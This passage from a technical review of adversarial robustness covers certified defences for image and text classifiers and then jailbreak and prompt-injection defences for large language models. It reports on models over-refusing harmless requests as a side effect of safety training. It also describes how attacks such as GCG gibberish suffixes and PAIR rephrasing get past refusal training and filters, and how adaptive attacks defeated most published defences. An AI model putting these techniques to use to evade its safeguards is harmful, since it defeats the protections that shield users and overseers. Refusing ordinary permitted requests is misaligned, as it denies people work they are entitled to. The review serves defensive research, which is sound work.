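The ImageNet figures have risen substantially since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. But the noise still lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the CIFAR-10 system gets 86.61% right at a radius of zero, while the best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. More noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy further. The zeros in the table are at radii above the sampling limit, which is about 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

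Dual smoothing chooses the noise level σ separately for each picture, because some pictures tolerate much more noise than others. The original proof does not allow this, since an attacker might alter the picture so that the system chooses a different σ. Sun and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds if σ is the same for every picture within the certified radius. They ensure this by also smoothing the network that chooses σ. The final radius is the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the class. They also checked their proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

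At most radii, dual smoothing beat the best earlier method that adapts the noise to each picture. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it reached 45.27%, against 39.15% for the earlier method. Yet at every radius in the table, some fixed noise level did better. Choosing the noise level for each picture lets one system work tolerably at both small and large radii, which matters to a defender who doesn't know how large a change the attacker can make. Dual smoothing took 22.58 seconds per picture on a current consumer graphics card, compared with 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing.

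No training method is best at all radii. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), a 2019 method without a denoiser was best at radii below 0.5, but methods without a denoiser lost accuracy faster than methods with one as the radius grew. The 2019 method trains the base classifier on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier.

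The adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench* average 76.36% under AutoAttack for an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, about 19 points more than the highest certified figure in the table. But AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound, because the smoothed classifier may well withstand many changes that the certificates don't cover.

Smoothing with this kind of noise guarantees very little under the more common L-infinity budget. Covering the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an L2 radius of about 1.74, and at 1.75 dual smoothing has a certified accuracy of only 8.83%. The usual 4/255 on ImageNet would need a radius of about 6.1, three times the largest in the table. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 would allow an attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps.

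### Carrying a range through a network

In interval bound propagation, the defender starts with the lowest and highest values each input could take, calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the next layer could take, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. The method needs no noise or sampling.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The inputs are 0.6 and 0.3, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The network computes

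h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), s = h₁ − 0.5h₂

and predicts "cat" if s is positive. For the unaltered input, s is 0.45. The bounds go through in two steps:

1. h₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. Its highest value is 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1.
2. s is lowest when h₁ is low and h₂ is high, which gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.05. Its highest value is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

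The lower bound is above zero, so no permitted change can alter the prediction. For a layer with many inputs, multiplying each positive weight by the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight by the upper end, then adding the results, gives the lower bound. Using the opposite ends gives the upper bound. An increasing function such as max(0, ·) is applied to both bounds. These steps take little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

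The bounds, however, are too wide. In the example, the lower bound on s is 0.05, but its true minimum is 0.15. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, and x₁ can't be both. If the attacker may change each input by 0.12, the lower bound falls to −0.03 and the proof fails, although s can't go below 0.09. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in a large network trained in the ordinary way the bounds soon become useless.

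Designers therefore train the network so that the bounds stay tight. They calculate the highest loss the bounds allow and minimise a mixture of that and the ordinary loss. These deterministic methods still scale poorly to large models, so Sun and colleagues, like many others, work on smoothing instead.

### Boxes around words

The same kind of bounds can cover swapped words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight similar words as substitutes for each word, subject to a check that the sentence still sounded plausible. The median review in the IMDB collection then has 10³¹ variants, and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

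They considered simply making the model treat all similar words as the same word. But each word would then have to share a vector with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, so over 19,000 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Some defences for text put a box around each word's vector, which spans the lowest to the highest number in each position among the word and its permitted substitutes. If a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first position and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the second. The network then processes these ranges as it would the ranges for an image. If the bounds on the output all favour the right label, the proof covers every combination of substitutions without checking each one separately.

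The box also contains many points that don't correspond to any word, which makes the bounds wider than necessary. To tighten the bounds, Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit closely within a box. Without this layer, they couldn't get certified accuracy above 52.2%, hardly better than guessing between positive and negative.

They tested their models on 1,000 film reviews using a genetic attack. This attack keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones. The results below are for a convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time.

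| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation (four randomly altered copies per review) | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bound propagation | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its values in the two columns. Those values are less than a percentage point apart for the network trained with bounds, but they are 0.3% and 35.2% for the network trained on randomly altered copies.

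Once the network is trained, proofs are quick. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. Training took two to four times as long as usual. The worse drawback was that clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The certified network got 14% of even its training reviews wrong, and making it bigger didn't help.

The 74.2% isn't comparable with the figures for BERT in the benchmark of eleven text defences, because the attacker there had a longer list of substitutes and the defenders didn't know it. Jia and colleagues' proof holds only for the list used to build the boxes. They certified small networks with fixed word vectors, and useful bounds are hard to obtain for a network as deep as BERT. Certified accuracy was 63.0% for a recurrent network, in which the bounds loosen with every word.

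### Smoothing over words

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it treats the classifier as a closed box, but it needs noise that suits text. SAFER, one of the defences in that benchmark, makes copies of the input, replaces each word in them with a random entry from that word's synonym list, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. The proof relies on synonyms having similar lists. If a word and its substitute share 90 of the 100 entries on their lists, the noise replaces either word with a shared entry 90% of the time, so swapping them can shift the vote by at most ten percentage points.

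RanMASK instead makes many copies of the text, masks a random selection of words in each, typically 80% to 95%, and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. A substituted word has no effect on the copies in which it is masked. RanMASK needs no synonym list, so its guarantee covers any substitutes for up to a certain number of words. But Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that the guarantee does not hold if an attacker inserts even one word. Both defences compare texts position by position, and an insertion shifts every later word.

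CERT-ED closes this gap by deleting randomly chosen words instead of masking them. Most of the copies then contain no trace of an inserted word. The guarantee is measured in edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

The size of the guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability q, and the attacker substitutes r words. With probability qʳ, the noise deletes all r of them, and the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The vote for the top class can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ. If its share was at least p, it still has a majority as long as

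p − (1 − qʳ) > 1/2

For q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the guarantee holds for up to five substitutions. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions. Even if every copy gets the same label, the limit is six edits for q = 0.9 and three for q = 0.8. To certify more edits, the defender has to delete more of the text.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on texts with random words missing. These are the results with 90% of the words deleted:

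| Dataset and task | Average words | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy of CERT-ED | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 38 | 94.84% | 91.72% | 3 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin, spam | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 94.22% | 93.18% | 5 |

A classifier loses remarkably little accuracy when it sees only one word in ten. Signs of spam and unreliable news appear throughout a text, and for both the median certificate is at or near the limit of six edits. A film review may depend on a few words, and the guarantee for reviews covers only two edits in a text of over 200 words.

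On SatNews, deleting 95% of the words raises the median certificate to eight edits, with accuracy still at 92.07%. RanMASK, masking the same share of words, certifies seven substitutions at 90.10% accuracy. CERT-ED did better than RanMASK on four of the five datasets, the exception being AG News, where the texts are short. On IMDB, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50% when it masked 95% of the words, perhaps because the model handles long runs of masks poorly. CERT-ED was also about three times as fast on average, mainly because its copies are shorter. Certifying one film review with CERT-ED still takes 5,000 copies and about three seconds on a data-centre graphics card. These certificates also hold with only 95% confidence, so for any one text the chance of a wrong certificate is up to fifty times higher than for the images above.

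Real attackers make more than two edits. On 1,000 film reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of CERT-ED from 87.9% to 54.0%, and that of ordinary RoBERTa to 8.0%. Smoothing evidently helps well beyond the certified radius, but there it is only an empirical defence. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it took more than ten minutes, which favours defences that are slow to query.

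### Can a certificate cover insertions through word vectors?

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which came a year before CERT-ED, presents certificates for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It treats each attack as a change to the word vectors combined with a change to their order, and adds a suitable kind of noise to each. For substitutions, it gives close synonyms a higher probability than distant ones, whereas SAFER treats all synonyms alike. On IMDB with BERT and little noise, this raised certified accuracy from SAFER's 86.4% to 89.6%. For insertions, Text-CRS shuffles the words at random and adds Gaussian noise to their vectors, as Cohen's method does to pixels.

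Its certified accuracy on IMDB was 90.8% for insertions and 91.4% for deletions, almost the same as the 91.52% accuracy of an undefended BERT on unaltered reviews. These figures count every review with a correct prediction and a certificate of any size. Huang and colleagues calculated that such certificates cover zero edits for any text of more than two words.

Their argument about deletions rests on Text-CRS's limit on reordering. Text-CRS adds up how far all the words have moved, and for a text of n words it can certify a total of at most n. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 200-word review, the other 199 words each move up one place and the resulting blank moves 199 places to the end. The total is 398, almost twice the limit of 200. Insertions face this limit and a second one, on how far the word vectors may change. With the published settings, the second limit is smaller than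 the distance between the two most dissimilar words, so the certificate can't cover the insertion of an arbitrary word.

The objection about reordering may understate the classifier's robustness. If the noise shuffles the whole text uniformly, the original order can't affect the vote, and a better proof might remove the limit. The second obstacle would remain, because Text-CRS, as published, certifies against changes in vectors and positions. A defender can't tell from those certificates how many words an attacker may insert, whereas CERT-ED gives that number directly.

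### Bounds on slope and curvature

A third approach starts from Bouri and Saoud's growth-bound matrix M, which limits how steeply each output can change with each input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second set of limits, T, on the curvature, which is how fast the slope itself can change. They prove that

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

and present this as a tighter guarantee. It is correct but looser than the old one. M already limits the slope at every input, so the first sum is enough, and the second can only make the bound larger. Any benefit has to come from training, where a penalty on curvature may produce a smoother network.

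On a collection of questions sorted into ten topics, Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for S-GBT, compared with 67.3% for the growth-bound matrix alone. The 90.7% is the accuracy under one particular attack, not the share of texts with a proof. They measured it only on texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Those were 63.3% of all texts, so S-GBT's accuracy under attack is about 57% of all texts. The 67.3% for the growth-bound matrix is below that method's 72.8% accuracy on unaltered texts, as one would expect if it counted all texts. If so, S-GBT is about ten points worse under this attack, not 23 points better.

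For the recurrent network, they also calculate the bounds only for the last step. These bounds limit the effect of changing the last word, but further work would be needed to limit the effect of changing an earlier one. The penalty may be a useful empirical defence, but it would have to be tested against an attack designed for it to confirm that. To count as a certified defence in Jia and colleagues' sense, it would need figures for how many texts the bounds protect.

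### Unchanged is not the same as correct

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, which is only desirable if the right answer stays the same too. It usually does for small changes to a photograph, but often doesn't for edits to a text. If a classifier correctly labels the review "This film is good" as positive, with a certificate of one edit, it must also label "This film is not good" and "This film is bad" as positive, which is wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in tasks such as judging sentiment. Certifying only against substitutions from a synonym list avoids most such cases, but the guarantee then doesn't cover any other edits.

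A defence can also certify a wrong prediction. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because test inputs have labels, but in use nobody can tell which certified predictions are wrong. None of these proofs covers changes outside its stated set, such as rotating a photograph or paraphrasing a whole sentence.

### A picture and a text together

Each certificate above covers changes to one kind of input, but a vision-language model can use some of them unchanged. Cohen's theorem assumes nothing about f, so f could be a model that takes a picture and a question and chooses from a fixed list of answers. If the defender adds noise only to the picture, the radius R holds for changes to the picture as long as the question stays the same.

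Separate certificates for the picture and the question don't guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same when both are changed. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by a margin of 1, and the worst permitted change to either input lowers the margin by 0.6. Neither change alone flips the answer, but both together can.

A joint guarantee requires noise on both inputs at once. The proofs for Cohen's method and CERT-ED can be combined for this purpose. If each copy has bell-curve noise on the picture and random words missing from the question, the answer can't change as long as

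Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) − (1 − qʳ) > 1/2

The first term is the worst effect of changing the picture by δ, and the second is the worst effect of then substituting r words. For p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the certified radius for the picture is 1.16 if the question stays the same. It falls to 1.04 if the attacker may also substitute one word, to 0.79 for three words and to 0.23 for six. Both kinds of change can reduce the same majority, so the defender has to trade protection against one for protection against the other.

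These numbers depend on a p of 0.99, which a real model probably could not reach. CERT-ED works on news articles because a tenth of a long article is still informative, but a ten-word question would keep only one word on average. The model would also have to answer from a very noisy picture, and the defender would have to run it thousands of times for each certificate. That would take far more computation for a language model with billions of parameters than for the classifiers in the tables above.

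## Do text defences protect large language models?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt altered to get an answer anyway. Defenders have adapted most of the older methods to stop jailbreaks, including detection, purification, smoothing and adversarial training. These defences stop many known attacks, but they often make the model refuse or mishandle ordinary requests, and few have withstood attacks designed to defeat them.

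### A forbidden answer instead of a wrong label

Some jailbreaks fit the usual definition of an adversarial example. If an attacker adds a string of meaningless characters to a harmful request, a person still reads the same request, and the right response is still a refusal. But a model can refuse or comply in many ways, so researchers need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an attack worked. These judges make mistakes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their judge counted as successful had failed.

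The attacker also has no reason to keep the change small. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that no person inspects the prompts, so an attacker can add any text that fits into the model's input. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation rather than the size of the change. They studied greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to choose a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It needed 513,000 model evaluations across two models. They estimated that such attacks take roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as attacks on images.

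### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, and a language model can recognise gibberish because it gives each token in it a low probability. A perplexity filter computes

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and rejects any prompt above a threshold. Suppose a request has 30 tokens with a typical probability of 1 in 20, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a typical probability of 1 in 10,000. The log perplexity is about 3.0 for the request, 9.2 for the suffix and 5.5 for the whole prompt. A long fluent request can therefore hide a short suffix, so Jain and colleagues also tested a filter that checks ten tokens at a time.

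Without a filter, GCG succeeded in 79% of attempts on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Both filters caught its prompts, but the simple filter also rejected 11% of the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and the ten-token version rejected 15%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter used alone and suggested sending suspicious prompts to a second defence.

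Their second defence was paraphrasing, a text counterpart of image purification. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rewrites the prompt before the protected model receives it, which usually removes the gibberish. This reduced GCG's success on Vicuna-7B from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. It also lowered the quality of answers on AlpacaEval by roughly 10%. But paraphrasing can't make up for weak safety training. Alpaca-7B, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, still complied with 88% after paraphrasing.

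Jain and colleagues also tested an attack that tried to keep its suffix fluent, but it seldom both passed the ten-token filter and worked. Attackers had found it much easier to fool an image classifier and a detector together. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the weakness of current methods for searching through text, and warned that better methods could remove it.

### Voting over altered prompts

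Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG's suffixes are fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random was often enough to reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence works like this:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a share q of the characters in each at random.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each response breaks the rules, and take a majority vote.
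4. Return one of the responses that agrees with the majority.

The third step turns free text into a yes-or-no question, which makes a vote possible. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of producing a harmless response, a vote over ten copies gives a harmless result 99.4% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the vote gives a harmless result 37% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

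With more than six copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The model has to run once per copy, and the altered characters make ordinary questions harder to read. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues found that a variant avoids much of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote does not flag an attack.

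SmoothLLM adapts the vote used in Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing, but its guarantee is much weaker. Cohen's theorem covers every change within a radius, whereas SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. An attacker doesn't have to use such a fragile string. PAIR, for example, uses a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent sentences, which are still understandable with a few wrong letters, and SmoothLLM only halved its success on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore replaces the random character changes with changes that preserve the meaning, which should also do less damage to ordinary prompts.

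### Training on prompts, embeddings and activations

Adversarial training of a language model still has an attack inside the training loop, but the loss has to do more than favour one label. *MixAT* (2025) describes a common form:

loss = log P(harmful answer | x′) − log P(refusal | x′) − log P(good answer | ordinary request)

Here x′ is the attacked version of a harmful request, chosen to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. Training lowers the probability of that answer and raises the probability of a refusal. The last term helps keep the model from refusing everything, which it can easily learn to do. In an early experiment with too little protection against this, Jain and colleagues trained a model that answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm".

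Adversarial training methods differ mainly in where they run the attack. R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes, which are real text but slow to find. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find noise to add to the embedding vectors, much like the PGD training of text classifiers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the noise to the model's activations, the vectors passed between its layers. *MixAT* paraphrases the harmful request and then adds noise to the paraphrase's embeddings, so that the training attack starts closer to the prompts people might write.

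*MixAT* compares these methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with little safety training. The first column of figures shows the share of 40 harmful requests that the model answered under at least one of seven kinds of prompt. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that it answered.

| Training | At least one attack succeeds | GCG succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
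|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, kept close to the original model | 97.5% | 45.0% | 93.2% |
| LAT, with ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5% | 20.0% | 38.4% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 74.0% |

R2D2 stopped the attack it was trained on but remained vulnerable to others, just as image classifiers mainly resist the changes they were trained on. It also refused two thirds of the harmless requests. MixAT resisted attacks much better and refused far fewer harmless requests, and its training cost about $11, compared with an estimated $192 for R2D2. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the attack figures have margins of error of ten points or more.

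Updating the attacks as the model changes during training also matters. When *MixAT* generated all the attacked prompts before training, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. Defenders of text classifiers often prepare their examples in advance to save time, and this result suggests that doing so makes the classifiers less robust.

Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from LAT, which they combined with noise on the embeddings. They ran PGD on the activations at several layers of Llama 3 8B and trained the model to refuse despite the noise. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests in their test. But in *MixAT*'s comparison, the released LAT-trained Llama 3 model answered only 63.6%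 of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, against 98.0% without the training. How much a defence appears to reduce a model's helpfulness therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests the evaluators choose.

More recent work has not removed this conflict. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the attacked examples with the highest loss. One version of their method reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Llama 3 8B to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of a set of simple, harmless questions. Another version kept the model about as useful as ordinary CAT did, but lowered the attack success rate only from 6.25% to 4.5%.

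Training with noise on the embeddings doesn't always beat training on text. *SecPO* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. It tested six versions of embedding noise on Llama 3.1 8B, and none gave a better balance of security and usefulness than training on a fixed set of text attacks. In one version, increasing the training attack from five steps to ten lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on a set of hard exam questions from 45.2% to 25.9%.

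Nearly all these success rates come from general-purpose attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

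Size alone was not a reliable defence either when Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested it in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They studied classifiers, for which an attack's success is easy to measure. They fine-tuned models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters and used GCG to add ten tokens to each text. On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

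Adversarial training was more dependable. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness, but more computation. At every size Howe and colleagues studied, doubling the computation used for the attack helped the attacker more than doubling the computation used for training helped the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues beyond the sizes studied, defenders might eventually gain the advantage. After training against adversarial text added at the end, large models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the text nine tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

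Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, without any adversarial training. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that told it to give a wrong answer. With enough reasoning, most such attacks stopped working. Separately, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed.

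Longer reasoning did not help when an automated attacker was free to rephrase harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, because the rephrased requests often no longer asked for anything the rules clearly forbade. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The invalid CIFAR-10 pictures had a similar problem, because the attack had changed the right answer.

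*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in open models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plainly harmful requests whatever the limit.

They also found that longer reasoning can do harm if the attacker can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

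1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p = 0.0001, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In tests of R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning chains that stayed free of the injected instruction's effects fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range of lengths. This is a serious problem if the reasoning contains a secret, but it matters less if the attacker needs to control the final answer, which may still be correct.

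In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) experimented with altered images and found that extra computation helped mainly models that adversarial training had already made fairly robust. They argue that to follow a safety instruction, a model must also still represent the attacked input well enough to apply the instruction to it. Nobody has yet tested this as thoroughly for text.

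### Word changes in ordinary classification

When a language model classifies reviews or news items into fixed categories, each text again has a correct label, and the attacker has to preserve the text's meaning. The older measurements and weaknesses therefore still apply.

Larger models can still be fooled, although Howe and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to word substitution improved somewhat with size. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that natural-sounding rewrites with a similar meaning misled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four sensitive classification tasks, and that the same rewrites fooled other models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues that word swaps against classifiers and altered prompts against chatbots exploit similar flaws, and that researchers should study them together.

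Certificates are easier to extend to classification by large language models than to free text, because smoothing only counts how often the model picks each label from a fixed set and doesn't need access to its weights. *CluCERT* (2025) used random synonym replacement to certify GPT-3.5's classification of film reviews and news items against a limited number of changed words.

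## Does a second kind of input make a model harder or easier to fool?

A second kind of input could make a model harder to fool, because an attacker who alters only the picture leaves the sound or text intact for the model to rely on. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) suggests that complementary signals "can compensate for compromised information pathways". But each extra input gives the attacker another place to make changes. In most tests of fusion models, which combine several modalities into one prediction, altering a single input caused errors unless the designers had trained the model to handle conflicts between its inputs.

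### Why one bad signal can outweigh two good ones

Suppose a car's vision system gets a score from each of three channels, and reports a truck if the average is above zero. There is a truck, and each channel gives +1. An attacker then alters the camera picture so that its score becomes −5. The average is now

(−5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = −1

and the system misses the truck, although two of its three channels are still right. The median, which is the middle score when they are put in order, stays at +1. To push the median below zero, the attacker would have to alter two channels. Capping the scores would also work here. If no channel could count for more than 1 in either direction, the average would be about +0.33.

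Channels are rarely equally informative, so designers don't simply use the median. If the camera gives +3 and the other two channels each give −0.5 because they register almost nothing, the average is right and the median is wrong. A model trained on ordinary data learns to let a strong signal outweigh weak ones, and an attacker can produce a strong signal on purpose. With only two channels, the median equals the average, and a conflict between them doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

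A missing input is a milder problem than a misleading one, because without the camera the other two channels still average +1. McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, made models more reliable when some modalities are absent. Robustness to missing inputs doesn't protect a model from misleading ones.

### One altered input out of three

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested fusion models with three inputs on three tasks: recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects on the road, and judging whether film reviewers on video are positive or negative. They altered one input at a time, using ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) or, for text, replacing one word per sentence. The table shows accuracy for kitchen actions and reviews. For cars, it shows average precision,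 which reflects both how many cars the model finds and how many of its detections are correct. The last column is for a model that never uses the altered input.

| Task | Altered input | Standard fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | None | 30.2% | 31.4% | – |
| Kitchen actions | Video frames | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Kitchen actions | Motion between frames | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
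| Kitchen actions | Sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars | None | 93.5% | 90.6% | – |
| Cars | Camera picture | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars | Depth from a laser scanner | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Cars | Depth from two cameras | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Film reviews | None | 79.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Film reviews | Text | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Standard fusion behaved much like the average in the example above. Two intact inputs were not enough to keep the prediction correct, even though the last column shows that they contained most of the information the model needed.

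Yang and colleagues' remedy, odd-one-out fusion, works in four steps:

1. The existing networks turn each input into a vector.
2. A new network compares the three vectors and outputs four probabilities, one for each input having been altered and one for none.
3. Four small networks each combine the vectors. One uses all three, and each of the others leaves out a different input.
4. The model adds up the four results, weighted by the probabilities.

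If the comparison gives a probability of 0.9 that the camera picture has been altered, 90% of the weight goes to the network that doesn't use the picture. In training, Yang and colleagues attacked each input in turn, with full knowledge of the new layer, and adjusted only that layer and the parts that follow it. For road scenes, this meant training about 3.3% of the model's parameters, which takes far less computation than adversarial training of the whole model. On unaltered data, the defence lowered average precision by about three points for cars, 2.3 for cyclists and 1.6 for pedestrians, but slightly raised accuracy on the other two tasks.

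The defence works best when the inputs contain mostly the same information. On road scenes, the comparison network identified which input had been altered, or that none had, at least 93.5% of the time. On kitchen videos, where the sound may contain information that the picture doesn't, it recognised unaltered clips as unaltered only 66.8% of the time.

It also assumes that the attacker alters only one input. That may not hold on the road. One of the depth maps comes from camera images, so a sticker on a truck could affect both that map and the camera input. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several inputs to future work. Ten steps of PGD are also a fairly weak attack compared with those that later lowered the robustness figures for image purifiers.

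### What is the right comparison?

An earlier study, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), was more favourable to ordinary fusion. It compared road-scene detectors that used a camera, a laser scanner or both. Without an attack, the best combined detector had a mean average precision of 0.361, against 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the laser scanner alone. With one sensor under attack, the combined detectors usually did better than a detector that used only that sensor.

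The two studies are compatible. All of Wang and colleagues' detectors did very badly under the strongest attacks on the camera picture. Whether fusion seems to help also depends on the comparison, because a fusion model usually does better than a model that has only the attacked input, but worse than one that doesn't use it at all. Designers rarely know which input an attacker will choose, so they can't simply leave it out.

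Adversarial training helped these detectors less than it helped image classifiers. When Wang and colleagues trained a combined detector on altered camera pictures, its precision on unaltered data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and it became less robust to all but the strongest attacks on the camera. Training against attacks on one sensor also made some detectors easier to fool through the other, possibly because they learned to rely less on the attacked sensor and more on the other one. Training against attacks on both sensors at once avoided much of this harm but made the detectors only slightly more robust. The study used 202 test scenes and a fast, one-step form of adversarial training. A stronger form might work better.

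### Sound and pictures

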